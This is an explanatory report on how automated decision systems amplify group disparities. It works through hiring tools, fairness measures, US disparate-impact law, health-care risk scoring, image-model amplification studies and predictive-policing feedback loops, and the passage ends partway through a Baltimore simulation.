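# Bias amplification by AI systems at scale, and whether ethics principles can prevent it before deployment

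## Terms, measures and the stages of an automated decision

Bias amplification occurs when an automated system's outputs show a larger disparity between groups than the data it learned from. The systems at issue rank job applicants, pick out welfare claims for investigation or match faces to police photographs. Most of the concern is about protected groups, meaning people who share a trait, such as race, sex or age, that the law restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. Many developers and governments have adopted ethics principles meant to prevent such disparities before a system goes into use, but people disagree about how far principles can do that.

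For example, a company with 100 branches might receive 20,000 job applications a year and buy a tool that scores each one and passes the higher-scoring ones to a hiring manager. The tool's developer starts with records, which here are applications from earlier years, with each applicant's schooling, past jobs and address. Each record has a label, the outcome the developer wants to predict, which here is whether a manager invited the applicant to an interview. The developer fits a model, a formula that turns a record into a score, so that the scores match the old labels as closely as possible. The company then picks a threshold, say 70 points out of 100, and the tool passes on every application that scores above it. A manager reads those applications and acts on them. The manager's action becomes a new record, and the developer may train the next version of the tool on it.

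A disparity can enter at any of these stages. The label in this case records what managers decided, not who would have done the job well, so a model could predict it perfectly and still reproduce the managers' preferences. Deleting race from the records may not help if the address stays in, because an address can be a proxy, meaning an input that is not a protected trait but correlates with one. The company chooses the threshold separately from what the model learned. It can change the threshold quickly, and where two groups have different spreads of scores, doing so widens or narrows the gap in outcomes between them.

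*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the hiring case, the score is a prediction, the shortlist is a recommendation, the manager's choice is a decision, and sending the rejection email is its execution. But no manager opens the file of an applicant who scores below the threshold, so for that applicant the recommendation is in effect the decision.

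### Reproducing a disparity, enlarging it and applying it to more people

Suppose the developer trained the tool on the records of one branch. Managers there had read 100 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and interviewed 50 people from A and 40 from B. The tool might then do any of the following.

| | Passed on from A | Passed on from B | Gap in rates | Shortfall for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
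| Managers' past decisions, one branch | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 10 points | 10 people |
| Tool reproduces the gap, one branch | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 10 points | 10 people |
| Tool enlarges the gap, one branch | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 20 points | 20 people |
| Tool reproduces the gap, all 100 branches | 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,000 of 10,000 | 10 points | 1,000 people |

When the company extends the faithful tool to all its branches, the gap stays at the ten points that one branch's managers produced, so a test for bias amplification would detect no amplification. But the shortfall across the company is now 1,000 people a year. The tool has replaced the judgement of managers at the other branches, some of whom may have been fairer than those at the first branch and some less fair. Whether the company now does more harm than before depends on how those managers decided, which the test does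 not measure. If the tool also widened the gap to 20 points, with rates of 50% and 30%, the shortfall would be 2,000 people a year.

The word "bias" does not distinguish between these cases, and *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) calls it overloaded. In statistics it means a skewed picture of something real, such as a survey conducted at workplaces that misses the unemployed. In fairness research it usually means a disadvantage for some group. The paper says training data and loss functions (the formulas that penalise a model's errors during training) can "induce, propagate, or magnify" bias. A model can therefore introduce a disparity that the records did not contain. Researchers have several formal ways to measure magnification, all of which start by comparing a gap in the data with a gap in the outputs, as the table does.

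### The confusion matrix

Selection rates don't measure a system's mistakes. Measuring them requires a confusion matrix, a table that sorts people by both what the system predicted about them and what was true. Take the tool that passes on 50 people from group A and 30 from group B, and suppose we could know which applicants would do the job well. In this invented example, 50 people in group A and 40 in group B would. The share of each group who would do the job well, 50% for A and 40% for B, is its base rate.

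| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, passed on (true positives) | 40 | 24 |
| Unsuitable, passed on (false positives) | 10 | 6 |
| Suitable, screened out (false negatives) | 10 | 16 |
| Unsuitable, screened out (true negatives) | 40 | 54 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Five measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | passed on ÷ everyone in the group | 50/100 = 50% | 30/100 = 30% |
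| Impact ratio | group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | 50/50 = 1.00 | 30/50 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate | unsuitable and passed on ÷ all unsuitable | 10/50 = 20% | 6/60 = 10% |
| False positive share | unsuitable and passed on ÷ everyone in the group | 10/100 = 10% | 6/100 = 6% |
| False discovery rate | unsuitable and passed on ÷ everyone passed on | 10/50 = 20% | 6/30 = 20% |

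A manager who sees only the shortlist would notice nothing wrong, because one in five shortlisted people is unsuitable in both groups, which means the false discovery rates are equal. But the tool screens out 10 of the 50 suitable applicants in group A, or 20%, and 16 of the 40 in group B, or 40%. Adjusting the tool cannot make every measure equal, since an imperfect system provably cannot equalise all its error rates between groups with different base rates.

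Which error matters most depends on what the system allocates. In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant and hurts the employer, while a false negative hurts the applicant. In welfare investigations, a false positive puts an honest claimant under suspicion. The choice of denominator also matters far more there, because fraud is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claimants are cheating, and a system flags 100 people, 15 of them rightly. The false positive rate is 8.7% (85 of the 980 honest claimants), the false positive share is 8.5% (85 of all 1,000 claimants), and the false discovery rate is 85% (85 of the 100 people flagged). An agency could correctly say that its system leaves more than nine in ten honest claimants alone, and a critic could correctly say that most of the people it flags are honest.

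Organisations can rarely fill in the whole matrix. The hiring company learns how well people work only after employing them, so it has no figures for those it screened out unless it deliberately hires some low scorers. It also may not know which group each person belongs to. Dehdashtian and colleagues point out that image datasets seldom record the race or gender of the people shown, and that researchers mostly rely on annotators' perceptions instead.

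### When a gap counts as evidence of discrimination

The best-known cut-off for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule in US employment law. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a difference large enough to prompt scrutiny. The EEOC's *Select Issues* (2023) applied the rule to hiring software, using the example of a personality test scored by an algorithm. In the example, 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%) advanced, giving a ratio of 50%, well below the cut-off. The EEOC also called the rule "merely a rule of thumb" in that document, which it has since removed from its website.

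EEOC (2024) sets out exceptions to the rule. A ratio below 0.80 may not count where the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. If the tool passed 5 of 10 people from group A and 3 of 10 from group B, the ratio would again be 0.60, but one more success in group B would raise it to 0.80. A smaller gap may also count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and this exception matters more for automated systems. With 10,000 applicants from each group, selection rates of 50% and 45% give a ratio of 0.90, which is within the rule, but 500 fewer people are selected from one group, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

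The stage at which one measures also matters. Under the same guidelines, agencies look first at the "bottom line", the result of the whole selection process. If the tool advances 50 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the manager then hires five from each, the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. The agencies would usually not examine the tool, even though it rejected suitable people from group B at twice the rate of those from group A.

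The law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, disparate treatment and disparate impact, and adverse impact belongs to the second. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait, as a company would if it had its tool subtract five points from every woman's score. Disparate impact arises when a rule that is neutral on its face shuts out one group disproportionately without good reason. The Supreme Court read disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) recounts the facts. The power company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements fell more heavily on Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The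 lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the requirements because the Act also covered practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". A model that is not given race as an input but relies on a proxy for it fits this description more naturally than it fits disparate treatment.

Even so, a disparity alone does not establish that anyone broke the law. A disparate-impact case has three steps. The person complaining must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the complainant can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. Many raw statistics fail at the first step. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the workers relied on the contrast between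 a mostly nonwhite cannery workforce and a mostly white one in other jobs. The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, since the imbalance could have many innocent causes. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), on the commission's vote to stop collecting workforce figures, describes them as usually insufficient for proof but often among the first things investigators checked.

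Equal selection rates do not clear an employer either. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had outperformed the others. The Court held that the city lacked a strong basis for fearing disparate-impact liability, and that discarding the results was therefore disparate treatment. Anyone who corrects a tool's results by group must consider that ruling, although the EEOC advised in 2023 that an employer who finds adverse impact while developing a tool can generally change it.

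It is unclear how much of this framework will survive in federal enforcement. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US executive branch on law, concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines are unconstitutional and that disparate impact should count only where it points to likely intent. It would also presume that ordinary job requirements are job-related. On that reading, a tool that unintentionally reproduced a disparity from old records would seldom be unlawful. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, disagrees in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that the test for any screening device is still whether it measures what the job requires. According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, the commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, but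 liability for disparate impact under Title VII remains. Employment specialists quoted in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (2026) had already told employers to keep analysing their procedures for adverse impact.

### What to compare a system with, and when to act

An impact ratio of 0.60 is bad by the standard of an ideal screen, which would pass every suitable applicant and nobody else. But whether the company should drop the tool depends on what would replace it. In the branch whose managers chose 50 people from A and 40 from B, their ratio was 0.80, so the tool widens the gap. In a branch where managers chose 50 and 20, the ratio was 0.40, so the same tool narrows it. This comparison requires figures on the human process, which employers were asked to keep by race, sex and ethnic group under the 1978 guidelines. Developers also typically try many versions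 of a model, and the EEOC noted that some may work about as well with less impact. If the developer had a fairer version available, improving on the managers' ratio is a weak defence of the tool.

The remedies differ in when they act. Ex-ante measures are the principles, design rules and tests that an organisation applies before using a system. The hiring company could run the tool on last year's applications, find the ratio of 0.60 and decline to buy it. Monitoring means repeatedly measuring results by group while the system is in use, and interruption means suspending, restricting or altering a running system because of what it has done. The company could compute selection rates within days of switching the tool on, but the false discovery rate would take months because the company would first have to see how well the new hires work. The tool would continue screening applicants during that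 time.

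## How models learn a biased pattern and when training enlarges it

A model learns the prejudice in past decisions through ordinary fitting. If managers invited people from group B to interviews less often than equally qualified people from group A, any input correlated with group B helps predict who was invited, and fitting gives that input weight. Nobody has to write a discriminatory rule or know that the pattern exists.

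Amazon engineers began building a résumé-screening tool in 2014. Reuters reported in 2018 that they had trained it on ten years of applications, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates from two women's colleges. The engineers neutralised these terms but could not rule out that the models would use other terms in the same way. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

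Terms like these are proxies, as addresses can be. Stoyanovich and Wood, in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, reprint an essay in which Kusner and Loftus (2020) discuss a parole algorithm. Its developer might delete ethnic origin and keep the number of previous offences, but that number partly reflects past racial bias in policing. Most data have some history of this kind, so the developer may have to choose between discarding nearly all of it and keeping biased data. Photographs have no column for the protected trait that a developer could delete, because, as Dehdashtian and colleagues note, the trait is implicit in the pixels.

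A disparity can also arise when a group is scarce in the records. Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, so a small group has little influence on the result. If 2% of the examples come from group B, doubling that group's error rate from 10% to 20% raises the overall error rate by only 0.2 points. If the same change to the model lowers group A's error rate by 0.3 points, the overall error rate falls and the model counts as better. Kusner and Loftus suspect that face-detection software struggles with Black faces for a similar reason, because its developers trained it largely on white ones.

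### A label that measured spending

Even when the records are complete and no decision-maker is prejudiced, the label may measure something other than what the developer wants to know. The best-documented case comes from US health care, where hospitals and insurers use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year in the late 2010s. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the predictions of one widely used product and the data behind them, which outside researchers can rarely do.

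The software was meant to find seriously ill people. Illness is hard to reduce to one number, so the developer had the model predict each patient's health-care costs instead. This looked reasonable, since sick people generally cost more to treat and billing records are thorough. The model did not use race as an input. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the study, the health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its programme and referred those above the 55th for further consideration.

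The researchers compared Black and white patients with similar scores from the model, using about 100,000 scores, each for one patient in one year. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that, among patients rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. The model estimated Black patients' costs accurately, but those costs were on par with the costs of healthier white patients. Because Black patients had worse access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and the model counted the lower spending as lower need.

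To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer ranking. They replaced healthier white patients just above the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill in both groups. This would raise the Black share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers did not test whether the patients given priority would then become healthier. They measured need by recorded chronic conditions, a label that reflects illness much more closely than spending does but still depends on a doctor having made the diagnosis.

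### Why the most accurate classifier can exaggerate a pattern

In these cases a model repeats a disparity already in its labels. Training can also enlarge a disparity. Suppose managers interviewed 60% of past applicants from group A and 40% from group B, and nothing else in the records helps predict who got an interview. The best estimate of an applicant's chance is then 60% in group A and 40% in group B, which matches the data exactly. But if the developer wants yes-or-no answers that are correct as often as possible, the model should say yes to everyone in group A and no to everyone in group B.

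| | Yes in A | Yes in B | Gap | Answers matching the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' past decisions | 60% | 40% | 20 points | |
| Most accurate classifier | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 60% |
| Model that samples in proportion | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 52% |

The last row describes a model that randomly selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B. It keeps the gap at 20 points but matches the labels less often (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%). The gap grows in the middle row because the model turns a probability into a yes or no. The effect also depends on which side of 50% each group's base rate is on. If managers had interviewed 55% of group B, the most accurate classifier would select everyone, and the five-point gap would disappear.

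Real records usually contain more information about each person than this, so the model defaults to the majority answer only in doubtful cases. A model that made no errors would not amplify bias, because its outputs would match the labels. Better information therefore tends to reduce both errors and amplification. When the information is poor, a developer may have to accept a few more errors to keep the gap from growing.

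### Measuring amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the measure on which later ones build. They studied models that look at a photograph and predict both the gender of the person in it and what the person is doing, or which objects are present. For each activity, they calculated the share of images that showed a woman:

share of women = images of the activity with a woman ÷ images of the activity with a woman or a man

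They then compared this share in the training labels with the share in the model's predictions for new images. Women appeared in 66% of the training images of cooking and in 84% of the images that the model labelled as cooking, an amplification of 0.18. The average amplification was 0.050 across 212 activities, each measured towards the gender that was more common in its training images, and 0.036 across 66 kinds of object in a second dataset. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification, and the average was higher (0.072) for activities where at least 70% of the training images showed one gender.

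Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found three faults in this measure. One is that it counts only the group that dominates an outcome. For example, a dataset might have positive labels for 40 of 50 people in one group and 10 of 50 in another. A model that wrongly rejects the ten positive people in the second group scores 0.20, because everyone it accepts comes from the first group. A model that instead wrongly accepts the ten negative people in the first group scores only 0.033, although both models make ten errors that widen the gap between the groups by the same amount.

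The measure also does not account for how common each group is overall. Men appeared in about 71% of all images in the object dataset but only 56% of those with ovens, so ovens were associated with women. The measure treated ovens as associated with men because most oven images showed men. The model exaggerated the association with women, and the measure scored this as a 0.10 reduction in bias.

Third, the measure does not show whether a model guesses the activity from the person's gender or the gender from the activity. The share of men among images with keyboards rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the predictions. When Wang and Russakovsky separated the two kinds of error, they found that the model under-predicted keyboards in images of men but over-predicted men in images with keyboards, so the increase came from its gender predictions. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men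 when 71.2% were. Adjusting the threshold for predicting gender cut the measured amplification over all objects from 0.040 to 0.001.

Their replacement has a separate value for each direction. The one that matters most for screening decisions, from group to outcome, is:

amplification (group → outcome) = average over all pairs of group a and outcome t of s × [P(model predicts t, given a) − P(t is true, given a)]

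Here P is a share of cases, and s is +1 if the group and outcome occur together more often than they would by chance, meaning P(a and t) > P(a) × P(t), and −1 otherwise. The sign makes an error count as amplification whenever it strengthens an existing association, positive or negative. The measure for the opposite direction swaps group and outcome.

Wang and Russakovsky illustrate the problem with 80 images, in which 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men are painting. Suppose a model labels 36 of the women and 6 of the men as painting.

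| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Painting, in the labels | 30 of 40 = 0.75 | 10 of 40 = 0.25 |
| Painting, in the predictions | 36 of 40 = 0.90 | 6 of 40 = 0.15 |
| Change | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| Sign of the association (s) | +1 | −1 |
| Contribution | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Women and painting occur together in 30 of 80 images (0.375), more than the 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 expected by chance, so the pair's sign is positive. The two contributions average 0.125. This is half of the 25-point growth in the gap, from 50 to 75 points, because the formula averages over two groups. By the same calculation, the hiring tool that left group A's selection rate at 50% and lowered group B's from 40% to 30% has an amplification of 0.05.

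Measured bias amplification depends on the baseline. Wang and Russakovsky tested a language model that fills in blanks in sentences, comparing its pairings of occupations and pronouns with several baselines. Amplification from occupation to pronoun was 0.137 when measured against an even split between "he" and "she", but −0.125 when the same outputs were measured against US employment statistics. Retraining the same model from a different random starting point can also change its amplification considerably while leaving its accuracy almost unchanged. Wang and Russakovsky recommend reporting confidence intervals, which 25 of the 48 fairness papers they surveyed had left out.

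### When training amplifies

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) used the group-to-outcome measure in controlled experiments. They randomly divided the categories in standard collections of small images into a positive and a negative class, then created two artificial groups by inverting some images. In a typical setting, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. A model could therefore use inversion as a clue to the class, just as a hiring model could use a proxy for race. For most settings, they trained at least 20 models to average out chance variation.

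Amplification was zero when inversion carried no information and appeared consistently when it carried some. It also varied with the model's capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern the model can represent. Very small models amplified most, probably because they could detect inversion but not much of the picture's content. Amplification fell as capacity grew, then rose again in the largest models, which could use both kinds of clue. The penalty that keeps a model's weights small had to be nearly three times as strong to minimize amplification as to maximize accuracy. More training data reduced amplification once the dataset was past a certain size, but models with very little data also amplified less, perhaps because they had failed to learn the biased pattern. Amplification was only weakly linked to overconfidence, in which a model is right less often than its stated probabilities imply,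 though in larger models the two rose together.

Hall and colleagues' most useful finding is that amplification depends on whether the group is easier to learn than the class. Early in training, the models relied on inversion, which marked the group, and amplified the bias heavily. They amplified it less as they learned to recognise the objects. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that inversion was the class and the object was the group, the models reduced the bias at first. In another experiment, the researchers overlaid a "group" picture on a "class" picture and varied which was more visible. The models reduced bias when the group was faint and amplified it when the group was clearly more visible than the class. If this carries over to people, the danger is greatest where group membership is obvious from the inputs and merit is hard to judge. That remains an extrapolation, because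 the researchers tested only images, two classes and artificial groups.

A study of school tests gives it some support. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, trained language models to score short written answers from a California science test on a scale of 0 to 2. About 14% of the answers came from English learners, and very few of these earned the top score. Even among answers with the same score, a simple classifier could distinguish English learners' writing from other pupils' fairly well (0.79 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The models therefore had hardly any examples of good answers written in this recognisable style.

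On all five questions the models widened the gap in top scores between English learners and other pupils. The increase averaged 1.2 percentage points, or between 3.4% and 9.0% of the existing gap, and was statistically significant on each question over ten training runs. Wang and colleagues show that this growth is the sum of two differences:

growth in gap = (false positive share for others − false positive share for learners) + (false negative share for learners − false negative share for others)

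A false positive here is an answer the model wrongly raises to the top score, and a false negative is one it wrongly marks down. Both rates are shares of everyone in the group. The effect is modest, and the researchers deliberately trained on only 1% of the available training answers, or about 1,400 per question. That resembles the shortage on smaller test questions, but it doesn't show how a model trained on all the answers would behave. Adding 20 real top-scoring answers from English learners lowered the average amplification on four questions, though only barely on one, and raised it slightly on the fifth. The scarcity of such answers therefore seems to be part of the cause, but results varied widely between runs.

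Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, approach the subject mathematically, with a different definition. They ask whether combining two groups in one model makes the difference in error between them larger than it would be if each group had its own model:

amplification ratio = error gap with one shared model ÷ error gap with separate models

If separate models for two groups had errors of 10 and 14, and a shared model had errors of 9 and 17, the gap would grow from 4 to 8. The ratio of the gaps would be 2, and any ratio above 1 counts as amplification. The analysis uses ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, so that the errors can be derived exactly. It adds a random compression step whose width stands in for the size of a neural network.

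Their theory predicts that a shared model can amplify bias even when the groups are equally large and neither group's data contains a misleading clue. With a strong penalty or little training, the ratio stays near 1. As training continues, it generally rises above 1 in models with more parameters than training examples and falls below 1 in models with fewer. Amplification can be especially large when the number of input features is close to the number of examples. The theory also predicts that making a model bigger will not always remove a minority group's extra errors. There may therefore be a best time to stop training, which depends on the model's size.

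Hall and colleagues, by contrast, saw the most amplification early in training. The two results are compatible because one concerns how often a model predicts an outcome for each group and the other concerns how large its errors are. A shared model can even help the group with worse data. Subramonian and colleagues trained a neural network on red and green handwritten digits after corrupting 5% of the red labels and 25% of the green ones. Separate models for each colour had very different errors, but a shared model did about equally well on both because the cleaner red examples also helped it read green digits. The formulas assume roughly normally distributed data and a linear model, so they are better for suggesting what to check than for predicting how a particular system will behave.

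### Image generators and the choice of comparison

An image generator has no single correct output, and could in principle reproduce the proportions in its training data. Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, instead appeared to exaggerate gender imbalances. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) used it to generate images of people in 62 occupations, with 500 images for each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared the share of women in these images with the share in training images whose captions named the same occupation. On average, the generated images were 12.57 percentage points further from an even gender split than the training images.

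They argue that much of this growth comes from comparing images generated from prompts that never mention gender with training images whose captions sometimes do. People who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions specified the gender for 68% of the female mechanics in the training data but only 30% of the male ones. A fair comparison would therefore use only training images whose captions don't mention gender. Women appeared in 25% of all the training images of engineers, but in only 10% of those with no gender in the caption. They also appeared in 10% of the generated images.

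| Comparison | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Captions worded like the prompts and without gender words | 4.35 points |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 points |

The last figure is a lower bound, since many of those captions state the gender and the generator nearly always matched it. The figure was 2.05 points for the captions that leave gender out. Both figures are statistically distinguishable from zero, so some amplification remains. The argument also concerns the cause and not the effect on users, who still get a woman one time in ten when they ask for an engineer without specifying a gender.

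The settings used to run an image generator can also change how often a biased pattern appears. Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image appears. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) altered only the settings for this process and left the trained models unchanged. The guidance scale controls how strongly the model follows the request. In a test with handwritten digits, where each digit usually had its own background colour, the usual colour appeared less often than in the training data when guidance was low, and more often when it was high. Strong guidance pushes images towards the typical member of a category, much as the classifier that maximises accuracy gives everyone the majority label.

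The number of steps had a similar effect. For the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of images that fitted the male stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. Image quality soon stopped improving as the steps increased, but the share kept rising. Roos and colleagues suspect that the small numerical errors from using few steps push some images towards rarer types. They did not estimate the share in the training data for lawyers, so this result shows that bias varies with the settings but not whether the model amplified it. A user who changes the settings may therefore get a different result from a test that used only one group of them.

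### What removing amplification leaves in place

Developers can often reduce amplification with a better threshold, more data, a different model size or different sampling settings. Hall and colleagues suggest checking for it during the tuning that developers already do to reduce error, though the check requires knowing which group each person belongs to.

Reducing amplification to zero still leaves the outputs as unequal as the labels. At nearly every threshold, Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. But at all realistic thresholds, its false positive rates differed widely between the two racial groups they compared. Its labels also came from arrest records, which reflect whom the police arrested as well as who committed crimes. A developer can aim for a smaller gap than the data contain, for example by reweighting,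 but must then decide which differences in the labels are unjust. Hall and colleagues point out that this may mean refusing some qualified people in the advantaged group while accepting similarly qualified people in the other.

The health-care algorithm would probably have passed a test for amplification too, since it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the developer to try a version that predicted a combination of health and cost instead of cost alone. This reduced the excess of chronic illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%.

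## How a system's own decisions become its next training data

The models in the last section learned from a fixed set of records. Once an organisation uses a model, the model's output helps determine which new records exist. If the organisation trains the next version on those records, it creates a feedback loop.

The loop often starts with selective observation, where an outcome becomes visible only after some decisions. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose 10% of borrowers in a district would default, but by bad luck three of the first ten do. If the lender then stops lending there, its estimate stays at 30%, because nobody in the district gets the chance to repay. If its estimate had been too low, it would have kept lending, and further defaults would have corrected the error. Employers have the same problem with applicants they reject, and courts learn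 whether prisoners reoffend only after releasing them.

In policing, the error can grow because officers record more crime where they patrol, and software that plans patrols from those records sends them back to the same places. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes discovered crimes, which officers observe on patrol, from those reported by residents. Only discovered crimes depend directly on where the software sent the officers.

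People can also drop out of the data by choice. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) point out that users who get poor recommendations from an online platform use it less, and so leave less data for improving the recommendations. In *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about language models, since a group that a model serves badly may send it fewer queries.

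### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues represent the policing loop as an urn of coloured balls. Each ball is a recorded crime, red for district A and black for district B. There is one officer, and each day has two steps:

1. The software draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching district and returns the ball to the urn.
2. With a probability equal to that district's crime rate, the officer discovers a crime and adds a ball of the same colour. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

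Suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. The researchers' goal is to patrol in proportion to crime, which would give B 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. The urn starts with ten red balls for A and ten black balls for B. On day 1 the officer goes to B and finds nothing. On day 2 the officer returns to B and discovers a crime, so the urn now holds 10 red balls and 11 black ones. B's chance of a patrol on day 3 is therefore 11/21, which matches the goal.

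The urn does not stay there, however. With n_A red and n_B black balls, and crime rates λ_A and λ_B, the chance that the next new ball is black is:

n_B × λ_B ÷ (n_A × λ_A + n_B × λ_B)

| Balls for A and B | Chance that the next patrol goes to B | Chance that the next new record comes from B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 50.0% | 52.4% |
| 10 and 11 | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| 10 and 20 | 66.7% | 68.8% |
| 10 and 90 | 90.0% | 90.8% |

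In every row, B's share of new records exceeds its share of patrols, so on average B's share of the balls in the urn keeps growing. B's higher crime rate counts twice, first through the existing balls that send the officer there and again through what the officer finds. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the long run B gets all the patrols, although its crime rate is only one point higher.

If the two rates are equal, the share of each kind of ball in the urn settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and the early draws. If the urn starts with ten balls of each kind, about a third of runs would end more than 11 percentage points from an even split.

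The proof concerns the long-run limit, and the drift is very slow when the rates are this close. Starting from ten balls each, B's share on the average path would be about 56% when A had 100 records and 61% when A had 1,000. Over any realistic period, early luck and the records the police started with could matter more than the drift.

The drift is faster when the rates differ more and old records expire. The researchers simulated two Oakland districts that had 609 and 379 past drug incidents and an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 new ones a day. Patrolling in proportion to the daily rates would send 56.7% of officers to the first district, but within 1,000 simulated days the urn model was sending all of them there.

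### Residents' reports and a correction to the records

Reported crimes limit the urn's drift toward one district because they come in from both districts wherever the officer goes. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the paper's formula gives B a final share of 53.6% in the example above, instead of 100%. The first of the two Oakland districts would get about 60% of patrols instead of the correct 56.7%.

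This result assumes that residents of every district report crime at its true rate. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which Akpinar and colleagues dropped that assumption. Their models, which used only victims' reports, predicted fewer hot spots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of how much crime there was.

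Ensign and colleagues correct for the loop by discarding some discovered crimes before the software uses them. The more often officers go to a district, the more of its records the police discard. Suppose B gets 90% of patrols over 1,000 days:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 100 | 900 |
| Crimes discovered, on average | 10 | 99 |
| Share of records kept | 90% | 10% |
| Records kept, on average | 9 | 9.9 |

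The remaining records are in the ratio 10 to 11, which matches the crime rates. Another option is to keep every record but give less weight to those from heavily patrolled districts, except for reported crimes, which don't need the adjustment. Survey statisticians do the same when some people were more likely to be sampled.

The correction changes only the inputs, so it can also work with commercial software whose internal workings are secret. The researchers tested it in 300 runs of a year-long simulation of PredPol, a product that police in Los Angeles and other US cities have used. PredPol models crimes somewhat like earthquakes, each of which temporarily raises the chance of another nearby. Without the correction, its predictions varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the true ratio. The corrected predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around that ratio.

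The correction accounts for how often officers patrolled each district, but not for what they chose to record. If they make arrests more readily in one district, the corrected records will still overstate crime there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may fail once recorded crime no longer reflects actual crime.

### A simulation of Baltimore

Semsar and colleagues tested the loop on actual crime records from Baltimore. They compared PredPol with hot-spot policing, a simpler method that sends officers to places where recorded crime has been densest. One version of the hot-spot method used the past month's records, and the other used about a year's.

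On each simulated day, the system distributed officers among neighbourhoods. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime there, so two officers would detect 75% of crimes. The detected crimes then became part of the data for the next day's decision. The researchers ran every system 20 times in each of eight settings, for 300 simulated days per run. The settings varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the crimes included (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and the share of crimes that residents reported (none or a random 40%).

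The table shows in how many of the eight settings each gap grew.

| Gap | PredPol | Hot spots, one month | Hot spots, longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police share, Black and White neighbourhoods | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Police relative to crime, Black and White neighbourhoods | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Inequality among individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |

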